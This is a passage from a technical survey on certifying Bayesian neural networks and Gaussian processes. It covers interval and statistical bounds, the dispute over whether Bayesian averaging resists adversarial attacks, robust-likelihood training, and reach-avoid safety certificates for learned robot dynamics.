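BNN-DP and RAC-BNN bound different quantities, so comparing their results is less informative than it looks. On MNIST, BNN-DP gave an interval of width 1.57 in 25 seconds, and RAC-BNN gave one of width 0.1 in 4 seconds. An interval of width 1.57 is nearly useless for a quantity between −1 and 1, so the result is a fair warning about BNN-DP. But RAC-BNN's width of 0.1 is just twice the chosen error of 0.05. BNN-DP's interval contains the averaged output at every input in T, whereas RAC-BNN's contains one number, an average over random inputs as well as random weights.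 If one input in a million fools the BNN, 2,520 random inputs have only about a 0.25% chance of including such an input. RAC-BNN therefore suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, but gives no protection against an attacker who searches for the worst input. The 2024 preprint calls its approximation of the outputs sound, while the abstract of the version accepted at the SETTA 2025 conference says "probabilistically sound", which is more accurate.

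| Method | Guarantee | Posterior allowed | Largest network shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight boxes | Sound over T, but very loose if the boxes hold little mass | Gaussian, or a list of stored networks | 471,000 parameters, traffic signs (bounds conflict with the stated settings) |
| Functional multipliers | Sound over T for the clipped posterior | Bounded weights, including clipped Gaussians and dropout | Dropout network with 11.8 million neurons and 0.5 million parameters, CIFAR-10 |
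| BNN-DP | Sound over T for the whole posterior | Gaussian, with independent neurons and layers | One layer of 512 neurons on MNIST, about 407,000 weights |
| Gaussian-process mixtures | Proven distance at finitely many inputs | Gaussian, with extensions to other distributions | Convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 |
| RAC-BNN | Statistical, for random inputs | Any that one can sample | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers |

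## Training models that can be certified

The bounds in the previous sections take the posterior as given, and they often give no guarantee when that posterior comes from ordinary training. Training for certification can make guarantees possible, but it reduced the traffic-sign network's accuracy from 98% to 72%. That loss is worth accepting only if Bayesian averaging does not already protect the model, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

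### Why averaging might be enough

Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. The data then don't show how the output should respond to that pixel. An ordinary network keeps whatever response its random starting weights gave it, which an attacker can exploit. A BNN averages over all the responses that its prior allows. If one of its networks raises the output by 0.3 when the pixel brightens and another lowers it by 0.3, their average does not change.

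*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea as a theorem. The data manifold is the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce, and it usually has fewer dimensions than the input space. The argument has three steps.

1. If a network fits the true function perfectly on the whole manifold, its loss is zero there, so the gradient of the loss along the manifold is zero too. Any gradient left for an attacker to use points away from the manifold.
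2. For any perfectly fitting, infinitely wide network, another one fits equally well and has the opposite gradient away from the manifold. The same group proved this in 2020 and conjectured that the gradients cancel in a BNN.
3. The existence of such pairs is not enough, because the posterior must also give their members equal weight. The journal version proves this through the link between wide BNNs and GPs. The posterior mean of a GP is a weighted sum of kernel values. If the kernel is a function g of the product x · xᵢ, its slope in a direction v is g′(x · xᵢ)(v · xᵢ). This is zero when v is perpendicular to every training input.

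The theorem for BNNs assumes that

- the layers are infinitely wide, and the weights and biases have independent normal priors;
- the prediction averages over the exact posterior;
- the data manifold is a linear subspace, that is, a flat sheet through the origin;
- the attack starts from a point on that sheet.

Under these conditions, the average gradient of the output perpendicular to the sheet is zero for a training set of any size. The average gradient of the loss is zero in every direction only if the BNN also fits perfectly on the whole manifold, which generally takes unlimited data.

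The result does not apply to individual networks. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the variance of the perpendicular gradient generally stays above zero. With a squared-exponential kernel, the training data are uncorrelated with this gradient, so the gradient's variance stays at its prior value however much data is added. The theorem may therefore help a system that averages many networks, but it is no reason to expect a high P_safe.

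A zero gradient at one point also does not limit what happens a finite distance away. With the squared-exponential kernel, moving a distance t off the sheet multiplies the posterior mean by exp(−t²/2). The mean shrinks but never changes sign, so such moves cannot change a two-class label. The theorem does not rule out a sign change for the kernels of wide ReLU networks.

The flatness condition describes images poorly. Some corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, but most pixels vary, and an attack on those is not perpendicular to the span of the data. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately for curved manifolds, because in many GPs only nearby training points influence a prediction, but they do not prove this.

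### Experiments that support the argument

The experiments matched the theory on a synthetic problem whose inputs all lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The average gradient perpendicular to this line was zero for the GP, close to zero for an HMC-trained BNN with 512 hidden neurons, and much larger for an ordinary network. Wider BNNs had smaller average perpendicular gradients.

Bortolussi and colleagues trained BNNs on MNIST and FashionMNIST with HMC (95% and 89% accuracy) and with VI (95% and 92%). The averaged gradient shrank as they included more posterior samples, and it shrank faster with HMC. Some shrinkage is expected when averaging vectors that point in different directions, so the level at which the gradient stops shrinking is more informative than the shrinkage itself.

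They then attacked networks with 512 hidden neurons, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST. The BNNs withstood the attacks better than ordinary networks did. The one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) did about as well as 15-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Stronger attacks normally find more adversarial examples, so the similar results could mean that the gradients were uninformative rather than that adversarial examples were rare.

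In a larger comparison of more than 1,000 BNNs, the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust to FGSM, whereas the more accurate ordinary networks were less robust. VI networks behaved more like ordinary ones. The attack strength differed between HMC, VI and ordinary training, so the plots can be used to compare trends but not levels of robustness. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small changes in the output instead of accessing them directly, was also less effective against BNNs. However, like gradient-based attacks, it can fail when a model's averaged output is locally flat.

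### Attacks that broke Bayesian networks

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found implementation errors in the code behind several claims of robustness, including those of Carbone and Bortolussi. After they fixed the errors, the evidence of robustness disappeared.

They also trained their own BNNs on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using HMC, ordinary VI, Monte Carlo dropout and function-space VI, a newer method that gives better uncertainty estimates. Simple PGD attacks broke all of them in three uses:

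- **Classification.** The accuracy of the averaged prediction collapsed under attack.
- **Detecting attacks.** A BNN can refuse to answer when the entropy of its averaged prediction is high. This failed to catch adversarial examples, even when the attacker aimed only at accuracy and ignored the detector.
- **Detecting foreign inputs.** When the task was to tell digits from clothing, or CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, attacks made the BNNs reject mostly genuine inputs.

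The disagreement may come partly from which gradient the attacker uses. Feng and colleagues say that an attack should target the loss of the averaged prediction, and that averaging the gradients of the networks' separate losses gives a weaker attack for the usual convex losses. Bortolussi and colleagues define their attacks using the averaged gradients.

Suppose there are two classes, and three networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, so the average is 0.60. If p is the probability a network gives the correct class, the gradient of the averaged loss weights each network in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.99. An attack that follows this gradient mostly targets the third network, which is already wrong and can lower the average by only about 0.003 more. The gradient of the averaged prediction weights each network in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.09,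 0.09 and 0.01, so an attack that follows it mostly targets the two networks that are still correct.

For someone who wants to deploy a BNN, the two sides' evidence differs in force because only a successful attack is conclusive. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics of vanishing gradients. Their HMC results suggest that crude posterior approximations are not the whole problem, although a finite network, a finite Markov chain and curved data also violate the theorem's conditions. The journal accepted the article by Bortolussi and colleagues in March 2024, before *Attacking Bayes* appeared, so the article is not a reply to that paper despite its 2025 date.

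In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) design gradient-based attacks that shift either a point prediction or the entire predictive distribution. Attacks on the distribution matter for any system that uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to request help.

### Changing the likelihood

If averaging is not a dependable defence, robustness has to be built in during training. Wicker's thesis considers doing this through the prior, the architecture or the likelihood. A prior could favour smooth functions, but a function that is smooth everywhere may be too simple to be accurate, and nobody knows how to express this preference as a distribution over weights. Searching for a robust architecture would mean training and certifying many BNNs, and the best one could still need robust training. Wicker therefore changes the likelihood, arguing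 that the training data do not contain the disturbances that will occur in use and that the likelihood is where a modeller states assumptions about data.

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, define the robust likelihood of a label y as

p_rob(y | x, w) = E over ε ~ p_ε of [ min over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of σ_y(f^w(x′)) ]

where σ_y is the softmax probability of class y. For each perturbation size ε, the formula takes the lowest probability that the network gives the label anywhere within that distance. It then averages over a distribution p_ε of sizes, which the user chooses. In most of their experiments the size is 0 with probability λ and η otherwise, so

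p_rob = λ × (probability at x) + (1 − λ) × (worst probability within η)

With λ = 1 this is the standard likelihood.

Replacing the standard likelihood with the robust one can reverse which networks have the higher posterior probability. Suppose two networks, A and B, have equal prior probability and the data are ten similar images. A gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each image but only 0.05 at the worst nearby input. B gives it 0.85 and 0.80. Under the standard likelihood, A has 75% of the posterior probability. With λ = 0.25, the robust likelihood per image is 0.275 for A and 0.8125 for B, and A's share falls to 0.002%.

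### One training step

Finding the true minimum is NP-complete, so Wicker and colleagues' variational algorithm uses IBP to compute a lower bound on it.

1. Draw a batch of training examples and one weight vector w from the current Gaussian.
2. Run the network with these weights on the batch, which gives the clean probability of each correct label.
3. Run IBP with radius η on the same network. Combine the lower limit of the correct class's score with the upper limits of all the others, and apply the softmax. The result is never above the true worst-case probability.
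4. Compute the loss, −log(λ × clean + (1 − λ) × worst), and add the KL penalty.
5. Use the gradient and curvature of the loss to update the mean and precision of each weight.

The weights are constant within a step, so IBP does not have to handle intervals of weights. The bound is differentiable, so it also works with other inference methods. For HMC, the same negative logarithm goes into the energy function that guides the simulated particle. The printed variational algorithm reverses the usual order of the KL term by putting the prior first, so anyone reimplementing it should use the standard objective.

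An example of the loss uses the input x = 0.5 with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.25. The sampled network has one hidden value, z = ReLU(4x). Its score is 1.5z − 1 for the correct class and 0.5z for the rival.

| | Correct score | Rival score | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| ε = 0.1, true worst case | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.646 |
| ε = 0.1, IBP | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.550 |

The robust likelihood is at least 0.25 × 0.731 + 0.75 × 0.550 = 0.595, and the loss is −ln 0.595 = 0.52. The standard loss is 0.31, and the exact robust loss would be 0.40. IBP overestimates the robust loss here because it bounds the two scores separately. Subtracting their weights first, as in the weight-box method, would give the exact value.

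An attack such as PGD could replace IBP in step 3, but it gives only an upper bound on the robust likelihood, so a network could score well and still be vulnerable. If the IBP loss reaches zero, no training example has an adversarial example within η.

Standard adversarial training of ordinary networks averages the two logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average. Wicker notes that the two formulas are not proportional, so they can produce different posteriors. How much this matters in practice is left open. In the example the two losses nearly agree, at 0.53 and 0.52, but they differ greatly for a network with no robustness. If the clean probability is 0.9 and the worst is 0.001, the average of the logarithms gives a loss of 5.2 and the robust likelihood gives 1.5. Under the robust likelihood, complete vulnerability on one example adds at most ln(1/λ) to the loss, or 1.39 at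 λ = 0.25. The robust likelihood also does little to push such a network toward robustness, which makes the starting point important. Wicker and colleagues raise η gradually during training, and they start robust HMC from a network already trained by ordinary gradient descent.

### What the training achieved

After training, Wicker and colleagues certify the average of a finite list of sampled networks. They run IBP on each network, then average the lower bounds for the correct class and the upper bounds for every other class. An image is certified if the correct class's average lower bound exceeds every other class's average upper bound, and the certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. This proves decision robustness for a device that stores the same list of networks.

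| Dataset | Permitted change | Inference methods | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | SWAG, NoisyAdam, VOGN, Bayes by Backprop, HMC | 75% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | the same five | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | SWAG, NoisyAdam, VOGN | 50% |

SWAG fits a Gaussian to the path of ordinary gradient descent, and the next three methods are forms of variational inference. The MNIST and FashionMNIST networks have one hidden layer of 512 neurons. The CIFAR-10 networks are small and convolutional.

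With the standard likelihood, certified accuracy on MNIST was zero for every inference method, even HMC, which resisted PGD. Training against PGD raised accuracy under PGD attack to about 80% but left certified accuracy at zero. Training with IBP kept clean accuracy and resistance to PGD at similar levels and also produced certificates. On FashionMNIST, however, PGD training noticeably improved the certificates when the researchers computed them with LBP.

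Networks trained with IBP might appear robust only because IBP is also used to evaluate them. To check this, the researchers used LBP to search for the largest change they could certify for each image. On average, this change was about twice as large after IBP training as after standard or PGD training.

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was only around 60%, so the certificates cover most of the images that the model classifies correctly. But they allow a change of only one colour step, and Feng and colleagues note that certified methods generally cover much smaller changes than the standard attack benchmarks use.

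The HMC chain in these experiments also explored only the neighbourhood of one solution, not the whole posterior, because it was short and started from a trained network. It used three warm-up iterations and 25 samples, fewer than 700 steps in total, whereas Izmailov and colleagues could need more than that for a single sample.

### Uncertainty and tuning

Wicker and colleagues also report that IBP training gives better-calibrated uncertainty, but they test this by comparing entropy on familiar and unfamiliar images rather than by checking whether confidence matches accuracy. After IBP training, digit networks became less certain about pictures of clothing while remaining confident about digits. BNNs given standard training on CIFAR-10 were more confident about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. IBP training reversed this for NoisyAdam and VOGN, but not for SWAG.

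The paper's printed entropy formula averages the entropies of the individual networks, so it leaves out the uncertainty from disagreement between them. The results therefore show that the individual networks became less confident on foreign data, which is useful but does not measure calibration.

Lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified accuracy of Bayes by Backprop on MNIST by about 50 percentage points. Training with an η below the size to be certified weakened the bounds, while an η far above it made learning harder for the variational methods. The researchers aimed for an η 10% above the size to be certified.

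They also tried drawing the perturbation size from a Rayleigh or an exponential distribution. This improved resistance to PGD by 4 to 5% after PGD training but worsened the results of IBP training, possibly because both distributions often produce large perturbations. With the scale set to 0.1, 37% of exponential draws and 61% of Rayleigh draws are above 0.1, where the IBP bounds become very loose.

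### Whether the result is still Bayesian inference

Wicker defends the robust likelihood against the possible objection that, because it changes the posterior, the method no longer infers what the data imply. Wicker argues that every likelihood is a modelling assumption. The standard one assumes that the training examples represent the conditions of use, and the success of adversarial attacks suggests that they do not. The robust likelihood replaces this assumption, and the posterior is still computed with Bayes' rule.

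Wicker and colleagues state that the robust likelihood defines a proper probability, but its values need not add up to 1 over the labels, because each label has its own worst input. In the worked example, the exact robust likelihood is 0.67 for the correct label and 0.22 for the rival, for a total of 0.88. One repair is to assign the missing 0.12 to an extra outcome that never occurs in the training data. Bayes' rule then gives the same posterior, so the inference is valid for the enlarged model.

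The method still departs from strict Bayesian inference, which would use the same likelihood for learning and prediction, because the trained BNN predicts with the ordinary softmax. IBP also computes only a lower bound, so a tighter verifier would produce a different posterior from the same prior and data.

For regression, the robust likelihood is a Gaussian that uses the larger of the squared errors for the highest and lowest outputs within the permitted range. Wicker considers increasing the Gaussian's noise instead, but rejects this because an attacker can push an undefended network's output almost anywhere.

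### Robust posteriors for linear regression

In linear regression the worst case has an exact formula. Let the prediction be θᵀx and let the attacker move x by a Euclidean distance of at most δ. The best attack moves x along θ, and the robust loss is, up to a constant,

(|y − θᵀx| + δ‖θ‖)² / (2σ²)

For example, let θ = (0.6, 0.8), x = (1, 0), y = 1 and δ = 0.1. The prediction is 0.6 and the error is 0.4. The attacker moves x to (0.94, −0.08), where the prediction is 0.5, so the squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Wicker's regression likelihood with a single perturbation size uses the same worst-case squared error, but computing it here needs no bound propagation.

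Sabanayagam and colleagues build their robust posterior by multiplying the prior by exp(−total robust loss) and normalising the result. This is generalised Bayesian inference, which allows any loss in place of the negative log-likelihood, so the robust loss need not come from a proper likelihood. The posterior is the distribution that minimises the expected total robust loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. It is no longer Gaussian, so they sample from it with a variant of HMC. A similar formula covers logistic and Poisson regression, where the worst case is one of two candidates.

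The robust posterior had a lower average loss under attack than the ordinary posterior on all seven regression datasets, with δ = 0.1 and a prior variance of 1/d for d input features. The gains were small, between 0.002 and 0.036 on losses of about 1 to 1.25, and the loss without an attack rose slightly on five datasets. With a smaller prior variance of 0.01, the ordinary posterior did marginally better under attack on two of the seven.

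For the robust posterior ρ, tested with the same δ as in training, the generalization certificate starts from

E_ρ[average training loss] + (KL(ρ ‖ prior) + ln(1/β)) / n + s²/(2(1 − c))

and holds with probability at least 1 − β over the n training points. The constants are

c = 2σ_p²(σ_x² + δ²)/σ² and s² = 2(cd − c + 1 + σ_x²‖θ*‖²/σ²)

where σ_p² is the prior variance, σ_x² the average squared length of an input, σ² the noise variance and θ* the true parameter vector. The theorem requires c < 1.

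The last term does not shrink with more data. In their synthetic test, Sabanayagam and colleagues use d = 5, σ² = 1/9, σ_p² = 0.01 and ‖θ*‖² = 0.5. If σ_x² is 1 and δ is 0.1, the term is 7.6, which would be several times the losses on the real datasets. The formula also needs the length of θ*, which is known only in simulations, so in practice a user would have to assume an upper bound on it.

The real datasets have standardised features, so σ_x² is about d. With a prior variance of 1/d, c is below 1 only if the noise variance is above 2, which is more than the total variance of the standardised outputs. The certificates therefore do not apply to the experiments on these datasets, which measure robustness only empirically.

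Robust training improves the guarantee in one respect. The certificate for the ordinary posterior under attack contains the term dδ²σ_p²/(σ² − 2nδ²σ_p²). With the same values, the denominator reaches zero at about 556 training points, and the theorem gives no bound beyond that. The certificate for the robust posterior has no such limit.

### Extending the idea to Gaussian processes

Sabanayagam and colleagues prove their certificates only for linear regression and observe that no notion of an adversarially robust GP existed. But a GP with a non-linear kernel is linear regression on transformed features of the input, so one could bound how far an attack moves those features. With a squared-exponential kernel, moving the input by δ moves the features by √(2 − 2exp(−δ²/2)), which is just under 0.1 for δ = 0.1.

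The factor ‖θ‖ makes the robust loss infinite, because this kernel has infinitely many features and the weight vector of a function drawn from the GP has infinite norm. Using a finite number of random features keeps the loss finite, but s² contains the product cd, so each added feature loosens the certificate.

Most work on "robust" GPs and related models addresses problems other than an attacker who changes the input at prediction time. Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski, in *Robust and Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, protect large-scale GPs against outliers in the training data. Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, allow for a prior and a likelihood that are somewhat wrong by replacing each with a set of alternatives. A GP that is robust in these senses still needs the certificates described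 earlier.

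## Certifying systems whose dynamics were learned

Robots and vehicles act many times in a row, so a certificate for one prediction does not prove that a whole run will be safe. In model-based control, engineers train a BNN or GP on recorded motion to predict a system's next state from its current state and a control action. To predict further ahead, they feed each predicted state back into the model. Errors can then build up, and after the first step the input is uncertain.

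*Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) used weight boxes to bound the probability that a sequence of predictions reaches a target while avoiding unsafe states. A longer version, *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023), added new ways to search for a safer controller.

### The reach-avoid probability

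Let xₖ be the state at step k, such as a vehicle's position and velocity. A policy π chooses the action, and the learned model is

xₖ₊₁ = f^w(xₖ, π(xₖ)) + vₖ

where vₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each state variable. The user names a goal region G, a safe region S and a time limit of N steps. The reach-avoid probability from a starting state is the probability that the system enters G within N steps and is in S at every step before that. A run that hits an obstacle fails even if it reaches the goal afterwards.

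Let Vₖ(x) be the reach-avoid probability of a system that is in state x at step k. It is 1 for every state in G. At the last step it is 0 everywhere else, because no time remains. For a state in S at an earlier step,

Vₖ(x) = average of Vₖ₊₁(next state)

over the BNN's predictive distribution. This is dynamic programming over time steps, whereas BNN-DP works over layers.

### Working backwards from the goal

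Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound on a grid:

1. Divide G and S into cells. Give the cells in G the value 1 and all others 0.
2. Go back one step. For each cell in S, draw weight vectors and build a weight box around each one.
3. Push the whole cell, the policy's actions on it and the weight box through the network. The result is a box that contains every possible next state.
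4. Find the lowest value of any cell that this box touches, counting unsafe states as 0.
5. Multiply the posterior mass of the weight box by that value, and add up the products over weight boxes that do not overlap. The sum is the cell's new value.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the calculation reaches the first step.

To simplify step 4, the published method sorts the values into intervals and gives each weight box the lower end of its interval.

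Suppose that, from a cell B next to the goal, weight boxes with a probability mass of 0.6 send the whole cell into the goal, and boxes with a mass of 0.25 send all of it back into B. The method proves nothing about the remaining 0.15, so it counts that mass as failure. Without noise, the bound for B is as follows.

| Steps left | Calculation | Bound for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 | 0.6 |
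| 2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 | 0.7875 |

With more steps, the bound approaches 0.6/(1 − 0.25) = 0.8.

The published pseudocode uses only one threshold per cell, the highest value nearby. In the example this threshold is 1, so it would count only the boxes that lead straight to the goal, and the bound would stay at 0.6 instead of reaching 0.75, which takes more intervals.

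### Allowing for noise

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite box can contain every possible next state. Wicker and colleagues choose a limit that each noise component stays within with probability η. They widen the box of next states by this limit on every side and multiply the cell's value by ηⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. In their experiments η is 0.99, so the limit is about 2.6σ.

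The factor applies at every step. With four state variables it is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, so a cell that needs ten steps to reach the goal cannot have a bound above 0.67. Increasing η to 0.9999 would raise this maximum to 0.996 and widen the limit only to 3.9σ.

### One network for the whole run, or a new one at every step

The bounds of 0.75 and 0.7875 rely on the assumption that the system draws a new network from the posterior whenever a run returns to B, because the recursion averages over the whole posterior again at that point. In their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues confirm that they certify this process, and describe it as common in the literature.

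Now suppose that one network governs the whole run. Every network in the mass of 0.25 sends all of B back to B at every step, so these runs never reach the goal, and the method guarantees only 0.6, however many steps remain. Even if all the networks in the unproven 0.15 reach the goal, the true probability is at most 0.75, so the three-step bound of 0.7875 is wrong for this process.

Drawing a new network at every step can also make the result too pessimistic. Suppose a corridor has ten cells, and the same 90% of the networks move the vehicle forward in every cell while the others steer it into the wall. The vehicle gets through with probability 0.9 if one network is drawn for the whole corridor, but with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 if a new network is drawn in every cell.

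A single network for all time steps is usually more realistic, because the posterior over the weights represents uncertainty about one fixed system. If a car is heavier than the engineers believed, it is heavier at every step. Influences that change from step to step, such as gusts of wind, belong in the noise term.

GP models of dynamics raise the same problem. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, points out that repeated one-step predictions neglect the correlations between states that are not consecutive. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2019) discusses three ways to keep one function for the whole run:

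- Draw a function on a fine grid before the run starts. The grid becomes too large when there are many state variables.
- Draw one state at a time, and treat each simulated transition as a new observation before drawing the next. If the run returns to an earlier state, the model then predicts the same outcome as before.
- Approximate the GP with a finite set of basis functions, and draw their coefficients once.

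These methods give statistical guarantees from sample runs. For a BNN, one can get a sound bound for a fixed network by changing only the order of the calculation. One runs the whole recursion separately for each weight box, multiplies each result by the box's mass, and adds up the products. With 500 stored HMC networks, of which 300 send B to the goal and 125 send it back, this gives 300/500 = 0.6. The fresh-draw method already pushes each cell through the same 500 networks, so the fixed-network calculation mainly needs extra memory to store a separate value for each network.

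### Improving the policy against the bound

The recursion can also choose the policy. For each cell and time step, the algorithm tries a list of actions and keeps the one with the highest bound. In the 2023 experiments, the list had 100 force vectors, each scored with 250 sampled networks.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of control variables, so for larger problems Wicker and colleagues train a neural network policy for each time step. The loss is meant to move the predicted next state towards cells with high values and away from cells with low ones, even for the worst starting state within a small distance. The printed formula has its signs reversed, so minimising it would do the opposite.

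The theorem about the best policy contains a more serious slip. It gives each weight box the upper end of its interval of values, whereas the certification theorem correctly uses the lower end. With a single interval from 0 to 1, the printed formula would give every safe cell a bound close to 1, whatever the policy. Implementations of the synthesis should use the lower end too.

Drawing a new network at each step can also lead to the wrong choice of action. Suppose a second action in B sends a mass of 0.7 to the goal and nothing back to B. With two or more steps left, the recursion selects the first action, because it gives a run that returns to B another chance with a new network. If the same network applies throughout the run, repeating the first action guarantees only 0.6, compared with 0.7 for the second.

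### Results on navigation tasks

In 2021, Wicker and colleagues tested the method on simulated vehicles, using variational posteriors. They estimated the success rate from 100 runs and compared it with the average bound for the cells where those runs started, all close to the goal. The table shows both figures before and after they synthesised a new policy.

| Vehicle and task | State variables | Simulated, before | Bound, before | Simulated, after | Bound, after |
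|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, no obstacles | 4 | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Car, zigzag obstacles | 3 | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, no obstacles | 5 | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

Synthesis tightened the bounds and, for the puck, also produced a better controller. The original bounds could be very loose in places. In a task with one obstacle, the bound was 0 directly behind the obstacle, although simulated runs reached the goal from there.

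The abstract mentions problems of more than ten dimensions. The largest is a car robot with 23 state variables and two control variables, but its certificate covers only one step, bounding the probability that the next action does not move the robot away from the goal. For the two largest robots, the grid also leaves out variables that do not matter for safety, which is sound only if each cell covers the full range of the omitted variables.

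The 2023 experiments used a puck with four state variables, three obstacle layouts, and an HMC posterior for a network with 50 hidden neurons. This posterior avoids the loss of probability mass that affects weight boxes under Gaussian posteriors.

| Layout | Policy | Simulated success | Average bound | Cells with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, one obstacle | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 63.9% |
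| v1, one obstacle | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| v2, three obstacles | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 48.4% |
| v2, three obstacles | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.597 | 62.4% |
| Zigzag, five triangles | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 19.3% |
| Zigzag, five triangles | Synthesised | 1.00 | 0.710 | 91.0% |

Synthesis raised the average bound by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8. The paper's introduction gives a factor of eight to nine for one task, which these results do not support.

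Some of the reported bounds are higher than the noise factor allows. The hovercraft's bound cannot exceed 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 from any cell outside the goal, so an average of 0.971 would require at least 40% of the starting cells to be in the goal. The synthesised policy for v1 has a similar problem. Goal cells have the value 1, and the average under the learned policy was 0.212, so at most 21% of the grid can be goal cells. Even if every other certified cell were one step from the goal, the average could not exceed about 0.785, but the reported value is 0.789.

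Wicker and colleagues (2023) may have averaged only over certified cells, or their software may have left out the noise factor. If the software left it out, the bounds are too high for the noisy process.

The certificate also does not cover what happens between steps. At the highest speed on the grid, the puck moves 0.175 per step, almost nine times the width of a cell. A certified run could therefore cut through the corner of an obstacle.

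### How the computation grows

For v1 and v2, the grid had 35 × 35 × 5 × 5 = 30,625 cells. Training the BNN and the first policy took about ten minutes, certification over 50 steps took six hours, and synthesis took eight hours, all on 90 processor cores. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so ten variables with 35 intervals each would need almost 3 × 10^15 cells. Wicker and colleagues also tested a version of the puck problem with up to 48 dimensions. The bound was still about 0.5, but only for a single step.

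With 12 neurons per layer, the average bound fell from 0.811 for one layer to 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. Sampling more networks raised the three-layer bound to 0.867 but took 1.5 times as long. This is higher than the one-layer bound with the original settings, so much of the decline came from using too few samples.

### Discarding unsafe weights

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) instead use the BNN as the policy and assume that the dynamics are known exactly and have no noise. They want certainty that the system will stay safe forever. They argue that a safety probability of 99.9% is not enough if millions of vehicles use the policy.

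A BNN with Gaussian weights usually cannot meet this standard, because a few of its weight vectors produce unsafe actions. Lechner and colleagues therefore limit every weight to within ε of its posterior mean and discard any draw outside this box while the system is running. To prove that the remaining weights are safe, they look for a safe positive invariant. This is a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can never leave.

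For example, let the state be a single number x, and let the policy's action change it to (1 − w)x, where the weight w is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The system starts in [−1, 1], and any state with |x| > 2 is unsafe. From x = 1, a draw below −1 or above 3 makes the state unsafe at once, which happens with probability 0.00006. If the policy accepts only weights in [0, 2], then 1 − w is between −1 and 1, so the state never leaves [−1, 1] and that interval is an invariant. The policy discards about one draw in 22.

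For harder systems, a second neural network learns the invariant by classifying states as inside or outside. A solver then searches for a counterexample, such as a state inside the set from which some permitted weight vector leads outside. If the solver finds one, the network trains on it and the solver searches again. The procedure ends when the solver proves that no counterexample exists.

This solver can handle a box of weights exactly. Uncertain weights normally turn a verifier's linear constraints into polynomials, but in a ReLU network the constraints can stay linear because each hidden value h is never negative. If a weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7, its product with h lies between 0.3h and 0.7h, and both limits are linear in h. Inputs can be negative, so the method splits them into positive and negative parts. An exact solver can accept weight boxes that interval bound propagation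 would reject, but it may take exponentially long.

The guarantee covers every sequence of weight vectors from the box, so it holds whether the policy draws new weights at every step or keeps the same ones. However, the restricted policy differs from the original BNN. With 1,000 weights and a margin of 3 standard deviations, the device would discard about 14 of every 15 draws unless it redraws only the weights that fall outside their limits.

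Lechner and colleagues also use the safe box of weights during reinforcement learning. The learner explores only with weights from the box, and if an update moves the mean weights outside it, the learner moves them back in. This works only if the engineers know the true dynamics, which the other methods in this section try to learn.

### From the learned model to the real system

The bounds of Wicker and colleagues apply to the learned model. In 2021, they acknowledged that a flawed posterior can make the certified probability differ from the true one. In their 2023 comparison of posteriors, variational inference gave a model with 5 to 10 times less uncertainty about the dynamics than HMC. The average bound for the learned policy was 0.399 with variational inference and 0.212 with HMC, although the vehicle and the obstacles were the same. They attribute the difference to the known tendency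 of variational inference to underestimate uncertainty, so the higher bound is not evidence of greater safety.

Simulation does not necessarily close this gap. The 2021 simulations ran on the BNN itself, so they can show how tight a bound is for the model but not whether the model is accurate. The 2023 paper's text describes simulations on the BNN, but one caption refers to the real environment.

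Test runs on the real system can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the learned model. If 299 independent runs all succeed, the success probability is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. This holds only for the tested policy and the same distribution of starting states, and the runs may be dangerous. Without such runs, a guarantee about the real system has to rest on assumptions that link the system to the model.

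### Error bounds for Gaussian process dynamics

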